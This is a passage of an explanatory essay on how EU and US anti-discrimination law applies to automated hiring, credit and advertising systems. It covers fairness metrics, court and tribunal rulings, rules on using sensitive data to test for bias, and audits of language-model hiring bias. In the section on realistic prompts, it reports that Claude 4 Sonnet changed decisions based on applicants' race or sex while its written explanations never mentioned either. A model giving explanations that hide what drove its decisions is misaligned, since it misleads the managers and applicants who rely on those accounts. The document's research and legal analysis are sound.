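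The Court of Justice may accept a looser link. In *WABE* (2021), it treated a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs as a neutral rule, but said that a ban on only large signs could discriminate directly, because some religions require a head covering. The narrower ban would not meet the British test, because some people wear large signs for political reasons. The Court has never said how strong the link must be.

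Amazon's abandoned recruitment model, which marked down CVs that mentioned a women's college, is a plausible case of direct discrimination. A model that marks down career gaps is not, because men have career gaps too. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) takes the more usual view that accidental discrimination by proxy is generally indirect. The argument by Adams-Prassl and colleagues is therefore strongest for a small set of near-perfect proxies.

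*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) proposes a definition that would exclude even some of those. Under it, discrimination is direct when the decision-maker treats someone badly and regards that person's protected characteristic as a reason to do so. An employer that doesn't know what its model has learned has no such reason. The definition fits ordinary ideas of blame but is hard to reconcile with *Dekker*, where the employer was worried about the cost of sick pay.

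A broad definition of direct discrimination also has a drawback for supporters of anti-subordination, because the ban on direct discrimination protects men and women alike. If attending a women's college is equivalent to being a woman, then a model that rewards attendance discriminates directly against men, and its developers would need a valid positive-action scheme to defend it. The rules on indirect discrimination give courts more room to distinguish a model that entrenches exclusion from one that reduces it.

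### Can a metric show that a model is lawful?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that fairness under EU law can't be automated because courts decide case by case whom to compare, how serious a harm is and what evidence to accept. The paper calls this approach "contextual equality". Legislators wrote the rules in general terms so that judges could consider a country's history and politics. A developer who picks one metric and one threshold takes these decisions away from the judge.

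In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in Britain met a two-year employment requirement for claiming unfair dismissal. The Court thought that this didn't appear to show a considerable difference. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.89, which would also have passed the American four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8. But the Court set no threshold, at 0.8 or anywhere else, and it often uses no statistics.

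Wachter and colleagues propose a common form of evidence instead, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, within each relevant category, and then averages the differences:

CDD = (1/n) × sum of nᵢ × (B's share of rejections in i − B's share of selections in i),

where nᵢ is the number of applicants in category i and n is the total.

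Suppose an employer advertises two jobs. For the first, 400 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and the employer selects half of each group. For the second, 100 from group A and 400 from group B apply, and the employer selects a tenth of each. Across both jobs, group B makes up 59% of the people rejected but 30% of those selected, a gap of 29 percentage points. Within each job the gap is zero, so the conditional figure is also zero.

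This is reasonable if people chose freely which job to apply for. But if recruiters steered group B towards the second job, the calculation hides the discrimination. Comparing applicants only with others from schools of the same quality would also hide the effect of group B's worse schooling. A court still has to decide which categories are legitimate, so Wachter and colleagues offer the measure only as evidence.

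In a second paper, Wachter and colleagues argue that many popular metrics preserve existing inequality. As Kelly-Lyth describes it, they test a metric by asking whether a model that predicted the recorded outcomes perfectly would satisfy it. In the screening example, a perfect model would select 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. Because it makes no mistakes, it would satisfy equal error rates and equal precision, but it would not satisfy equal selection rates. By their argument, equal error rates and equal precision are hard to reconcile with the law's aim of substantive equality because they treat the difference between 500 and 300 as neutral.

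Advocate General Juliane Kokott's opinion to the Court in *YS v NK* comes close to the anti-subordination view, since its reasoning depends on which group is already ahead. A man complained that an Austrian cut to large pensions affected mostly men. Kokott answered that men had more of these pensions because they earned more and held more senior posts. She reasoned that the cut needed less justification because it didn't worsen the existing inequality between the sexes.

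But Weerts and colleagues (2023) warn that the Court doesn't reason this way consistently and often leaves its idea of equality unstated. They also object to using any metric as a substitute for finding the cause of a disparity. A developer can equalise results by making them worse for the better-off group, but the Court has rejected levelling down as a remedy. *Cresco* (2019) concerned an Austrian law that gave a paid holiday on Good Friday only to members of certain churches. The Court held that employers had to extend the benefit to other workers until the legislature restored equal treatment.

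The positive-action cases further limit Wachter and colleagues' second argument. If group B's lower success rate is real, equalising selection rates usually requires the kind of automatic preference that those cases rule out. The argument is therefore a more persuasive reason to make employers justify a gap in selection rates than to make them close it.

### What courts and tribunals have decided

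On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna issued the best-known European ruling on a workplace algorithm. The case concerned Deliveroo, a food delivery company that ranked its Italian riders partly by reliability. Riders could lose points if they missed a booked session or cancelled less than 24 hours before it. Those with better records could book earlier on the weekly booking day, so lower-ranked riders had fewer sessions to choose from.

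Three trade unions sued, arguing that the system penalised riders who joined a strike. Deliveroo replied that it treated all late cancellations alike and didn't know the reasons for them. The court held that a neutral ranking that ignored these reasons put strikers at a particular disadvantage. It treated union activity as an expression of belief, which the EU employment directive protects. *Counterfactual fairness*, a study of the algorithm, notes that Deliveroo already protected riders' scores after an accident at work or a fault in the platform, so the court concluded that ignoring other reasons for absence was a deliberate choice. It ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000. By then, Deliveroo had stopped using the ranking.

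The system was therefore unlawful because it was blind to differences in people's circumstances. The ruling binds only the parties, but its reasoning would apply to a hiring model that counts all career gaps equally, including those for illness or maternity leave.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided a credit scoring case in March 2018. The tribunal is a specialised body outside the ordinary courts that can prohibit a practice and back the order with a conditional fine. A lender had refused a man credit to buy building materials online, although he had no record of missed payments. The lender's score used sex, age, first language and place of residence, and he would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

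Here the lender's scoring table openly used protected characteristics. The tribunal objected that the lender had judged the man by other people's payment records instead of his own income and history. It found discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000. The lender's statistics may have been accurate, but that did not justify using those characteristics.

### What equality bodies and regulators have found

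Equality bodies investigate complaints and publish findings, but in the Netherlands and France these findings are not legally binding. Two have examined Facebook's delivery of job advertisements, the same automated step that the US housing settlement addressed. The campaign group Global Witness bought advertisements for several occupations without asking Facebook to target either sex. Facebook showed some, such as those for mechanics, mostly to men, and others mostly to women.

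The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. In October 2025, the French Defender of Rights similarly found that Meta had discriminated indirectly. It recommended that Meta make its delivery of these advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to respond. Neither body needed access to Facebook's code, because the difference in audiences was enough to require an explanation.

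The defendant can rebut such a presumption. In 2022, a Dutch student complained that the face detection in her university's online exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute found that her experience, together with research on similar software, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university. In October 2023, it decided that the university had met that burden with data from the exams, but criticised its handling of her complaint.

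The Dutch data protection authority examined the tax administration's model for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The model used Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, so non-citizens could receive higher scores and closer scrutiny. The authority found the processing discriminatory and therefore unlawful under privacy law. Weerts and colleagues observe that although nationality was an explicit input, the authority analysed the case more like indirect discrimination. The authority reasoned that officials could have checked residence status, which was relevant to eligibility, with less risk of discrimination.

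*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) classifies another Dutch system as indirect discrimination. The student finance agency DUO selected students for checks on whether they lived away from their parents, and its process disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background. The classification is the researchers' legal assessment, not a court's.

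### Using sensitive data to find bias

The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits companies from processing the ethnicity data that a test for ethnic bias usually requires. The ban also covers data on health, religion, political opinions, union membership and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Exceptions include explicit consent, but job applicants may not feel free to refuse. Estimating ethnicity from surnames, as Meta did in the United States, probably falls under the ban too, because the Court held in 2022 that the ban can cover data that indirectly reveal such facts.

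The EU's AI Act added a further exception in 2024, but only for companies that develop high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it in July 2026 with Article 4a. The article extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. An employer that buys a screening model can therefore test it for ethnic bias without relying on the vendor.

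The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies strong security measures, such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

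The processing must also be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed only "necessary", but Parliament and the Council raised the standard, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi still argues, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), that the new law weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. The wider permission exposes more people's data to misuse, but without it many employers couldn't find out whether their models disadvantage an ethnic group.

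Article 4a's permission to test for bias took effect before the main duty, which requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. The Omnibus postponed that duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI built into regulated products, it applies from 2 August 2028. Organisations that only use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other systems, may test under Article 4a but don't have to. The equality directives apply throughout, so an employer that doesn't test can still lose a discrimination case.

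### Does permission to correct bias allow separate treatment?

Article 4a removes a privacy obstacle, but it does not address treating applicants differently by group or create an exception to the equality directives. A company that uses ethnicity data to find a gap and then gives each group its own cutoff still has to justify the cutoffs as positive action. Weerts and colleagues compare group-specific cutoffs to quotas and describe trying to keep them lawful as walking a tightrope.

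The conditions are also easier to meet for some corrections than for others. A developer needs the ethnicity of people in past records to reweight its training data, and can delete that information when the new model is ready. Separate cutoffs require the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with strict necessity and deletion.

Article 4a doesn't cover data about a person's sex, so ordinary privacy rules govern its use. An employer may often hold this data already, so the main constraint is the limits on positive action.

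Corrections that don't depend on an applicant's own group are legally safer. An employer can replace ratings from biased supervisors, drop a penalty for maternity leave or choose an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, and each of these changes the rule for everyone. A man who loses an interview as a result could claim indirect discrimination, but the employer could answer that the new model measures performance better or that it was the less discriminatory option employers must look for under *Bilka* and *CHEZ*.

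## Which principle do language models follow, and which are they told to follow?

Language models don't consistently follow either principle. In several hiring tests, models released since 2024 slightly favoured applicants with names associated with Black people or women, but other tests found no difference or an advantage for men. Developers' written rules don't specify which principle to follow. Anthropic, for example, tells its Claude models to weigh both equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups, without ranking them.

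A language model learns to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. Even an employer with no hiring records can paste a job advertisement and a résumé into one and ask whether to interview the applicant. Engineers could delete group membership from the fixed list of inputs to the screening model described earlier, but a language model receives the whole résumé, including the name, pronouns, colleges and clubs, which its training text has already linked to race and sex.

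The employer writes "do not discriminate" in the prompt, the text it gives the model, instead of choosing a metric or a cutoff. That instruction could mean ignoring group membership or avoiding unequal results, and no line of code shows which meaning the model applies. One rule about groups also won't suit all of a model's uses. A city in Texas may use the same model as a public employer in Hesse, where the law can require a tie-break for women, and other customers may use it to explain history or draw pictures.

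### Changing only the name or the stated group

In 2023, Anthropic researchers tested Claude 2.0, a model that is now several generations old. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, put 70 yes-or-no decisions to it, such as whether to offer someone a job, approve a mortgage or grant parole. A yes always helped the person. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 questions, and recorded the probability p that the model gave to "yes". Their score for a group is

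log[p / (1 − p)] for that group − log[p / (1 − p)] for a 60-year-old white man,

averaged over questions that are otherwise the same. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. When the prompts used names instead of stating race and gender, the racial preferences shrank, and the preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

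Tamkin and colleagues call a preference in either direction discrimination and aim for a score of zero, which is an anti-classification standard. The results don't fit anti-subordination well either, because the model worsened the position of older applicants, who often struggle to find work.

### Why instructions failed in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that instructions against bias can stop working when a prompt looks more like one an employer would write. They tested leading commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models, which anyone can download and modify (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B). The models decided whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or sex. Every prompt contained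 one of four such instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the open models' interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than about two percentage points.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details added, Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 points, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was about 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and about 15 with particular wordings. The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. A gap of 12 points breaks the four-fifths rule whenever the favoured group's interview rate is below 60%.

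Why the instructions failed is only partly clear. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before they answered removed the gap with the Meta prompt, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Employers therefore need to test the exact prompt they will use, and retest it whenever it changes.

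The models' written reasoning didn't reveal when an applicant's apparent race or sex had affected a decision. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when one of these changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either, so a manager who relied on them would have had no reason to object.

Removing names wasn't enough either. Applicants in an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, did better than those in the equivalent network at Georgetown or Emory. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) similarly reports that small cultural details in anonymised résumés were enough to produce a ranking of eight groups that recurred, with some variation, across 18 models.

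### Editing race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model itself. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers compared the average activations for prompts about Black people and about white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction that tracks race. Let u be that direction with length 1, and b the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. They replaced each activation v with

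v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If prompts about white people average 6 along this direction and prompts about Black people average 2, every applicant's value becomes 4, and the rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer of the model.

In most tests this reduced the gaps to less than one point, and no gap exceeded 2.5 points. It also reduced the gaps caused by college names, even though the researchers had found the directions using invented decisions that involved no real résumés. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma-2, but by 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3 model.

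The method resembles Yang and Dobbie's, which gives everyone the same value for race when a model makes predictions. Developers need group data during training to find the direction, but their purpose can still be group-blind because they aren't aiming for a particular result. The edit requires access to the model's activations, which an employer using a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have.

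The preference that helped Black and female applicants was a poor remedy for exclusion, because it depended on the wording of the prompt and not on whether the employer had ever excluded them. Supporters of anti-subordination might still regret losing it.

### Conflicting results in 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found preferences in the same direction, though mostly smaller. They created pairs of fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real US job postings, with identical records and different names, and asked 14 models whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. These are the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points:

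| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Male rate minus female rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Neither of GPT-5.4-mini's gaps is distinguishable from zero, nor is Gemini's gap by sex. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names, and its gap was larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found among large US employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the old bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they had only one model from before 2024 and didn't test the cause.

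A model with a small average gap can still treat many pairs of applicants differently. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Even the most consistent newer model did so in 547 pairs. Blindness requires the same answer for otherwise identical files, so none of these models was blind, including those with no average gap. Race may not explain every difference, because two white names might also have received different answers, and the audit didn't test this.

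Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found an advantage for men when they asked language models about salaries instead of interviews. They wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same, and asked five models what the person should earn. All five gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. However, the versions also described men and women differently, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

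The researchers then used identical descriptions on 300 résumés. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Differences in the descriptions therefore account for much of the original gap. Two of the five models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were also old by then. Still, an employer that checks only who gets an interview could miss a gender gap in the salaries the same model suggests.

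Other studies found little or no effect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) changed only the person's name in hiring, lending and medical triage cases. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The results ruled out a hiring penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking, but not larger penalties in lending or triage.

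*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports little or no average bias when models have a clear job description, which Karvonen and Marks' prompts usually lacked. In one of the exceptions, a model called Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

Grouping people by race alone can also hide a bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. Averaging the scores of all Black applicants would partly cancel out these differences.

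Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers indicate a person's group. Tonneau and colleagues compared cues such as names, dialect and explicit statements in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). They found that an audit using only one cue would get the direction of a group difference wrong in a quarter to a third of cases.

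Names can also suggest more than race. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), two models judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for people with Black and white names. White men's names scored lowest in every comparison that remained after the benchmark's checks, but its developers wrote that this was the result they would most expect a replication to overturn.

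### When a difference between groups matters

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where this was clearly wrong. Showing a range of people might suit a request for pictures of doctors, but here it falsified the history of a racist regime.

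Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, cite this episode as one example of a wider failure to distinguish fair differentiation from prejudice. They also describe Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They use "difference awareness" for a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike.

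Their own test has eight parts, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. A difference between groups matters in only half the questions. Four parts ask about facts or law. One question describes a clothing shop that bans headwear for its employees and asks which item the shop might refuse to let an interviewee wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four parts ask for value judgments, such as whether a stereotype does more harm to one group than another.

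The researchers calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct answers where a difference matters / all questions where one matters

contextual awareness = correct answers where a difference matters / (those answers + answers that single out a group where no difference matters)

Suppose a model correctly identifies the relevant group in 600 of 1,000 questions where groups should be treated differently, but also singles out a group in 200 of another 1,000 where they should be treated alike. It scores 60% on the first measure and 75% on the second, because 600 of the 800 times it singled out a group were correct. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on the first measure, even if it does well on most older benchmarks.

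Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95% on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 75% on the new measures. More capable models were better at avoiding false distinctions, but not at recognising real ones. When the researchers added instructions against bias to three of the larger models, the models recognised fewer real distinctions in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences led models to also distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

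Only the value questions require a choice between the two principles. On the factual questions, a supporter of anti-classification can want accurate employment statistics and still oppose using them to set preferences. One part of the value questions is about whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit a particular racial group into an occupation, and models score well by singling out marginalised groups that are under-represented. A supporter of anti-classification could know the facts and still reject that answer. Wang and colleagues accept that people may disagree with the values in these parts and advise against averaging all eight scores.

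Even the legal questions can become outdated. They reflect US law at the end of 2024, before the Supreme Court decided *Ames* and the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on affirmative action.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its general-purpose models to behave. It lists, "in no particular order", values that Claude has to weigh when they conflict, including "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "Protection of vulnerable groups". The first sounds closer to anti-classification and the second to anti-subordination, though neither phrase commits Anthropic to a legal theory. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, so it leaves Claude to decide how much weight to give each value in a particular case.

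Anthropic has a firmer rule about illegal discrimination. By default, it wants Claude never to facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, including discrimination based on protected characteristics, even if a business that builds on Claude instructs it to. Users are people who interact with the model, so the rule would cover an applicant who answers its questions in an online interview. An applicant whose résumé the employer uploads would usually be a third party, whom it doesn't cover. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to follow instructions to behave illegally or seriously harm others, which gives third parties some protection.

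The word "illegal" also makes the rule depend on the country. Preferring a woman over an equally qualified man could be lawful for a public employer in Germany, while a US employer would normally need a valid affirmative action plan. Claude can't apply the rule correctly without knowing where the employer is and whether it has adopted such a plan.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly describes how the company wants its models to behave, including a "chain of command" for deciding whose instructions take priority. The February 2025 version, as outlined in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes a rule headed "Uphold fairness", a heading that supporters of either principle could accept. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document, so only tests can show whether a model follows its developer's written rules.

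### The federal order on neutral models

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

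In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable use policies and summaries of how a model works. The order and the guidance cover federal purchases, so they don't govern which model a private employer uses. They could still affect private customers if developers sell the same model to them and to the government.

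The order and Wang and colleagues set much the same standard on facts. A model that denies a real difference in employment figures fails both the order's truth-seeking principle and the difference awareness test. They differ on values, because the order's description of diversity, equity and inclusion includes ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, which many supporters of anti-subordination rely on. It is also unclear how the neutrality principle applies to preferences like those Karvonen and Marks found, since nobody has shown that developers intended them.

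### Who could be liable

The employer faces the clearest risk. If it writes in a prompt that the model should favour one race or sex, the prompt is evidence of disparate treatment, and the employer would need a remedial plan that satisfies *Weber* and *Johnson*. If the model has a preference that nobody asked for, it is less certain that a US applicant could prove intent. The applicant could repeat the decision with only the name changed, which is close to *Bostock*'s test for causation, but a different answer wouldn't show what the employer intended. If the model produces unequal results across many applicants, the applicant could bring a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof of intent. After *Ames*, a white or male applicant who brings a disparate treatment claim faces the same standard as anyone else.

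In the EU, where direct discrimination doesn't require intent, an employer whose model marks down a résumé for having a woman's name would have almost no defence. If the name suggests an ethnic group, a court would first have to decide whether the link between the name and ethnic origin was close enough for the treatment to be direct discrimination.

A vendor that sells a hiring product built on a language model could be liable as the employer's agent. Mobley is suing Workday on this theory. The company that developed the underlying model is further removed from the hiring decision, especially if it supplied a general tool and the employer wrote the prompt. Colorado's new law will divide liability between developers and employers according to fault.

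A wrong answer about history or law isn't normally discrimination by itself, because nobody has lost a job or a loan. But if a shop manager asks a model about the headwear rule, is told that it applies equally to everyone and then turns away an applicant in a hijab, the shop could be liable for failing to accommodate her religion.
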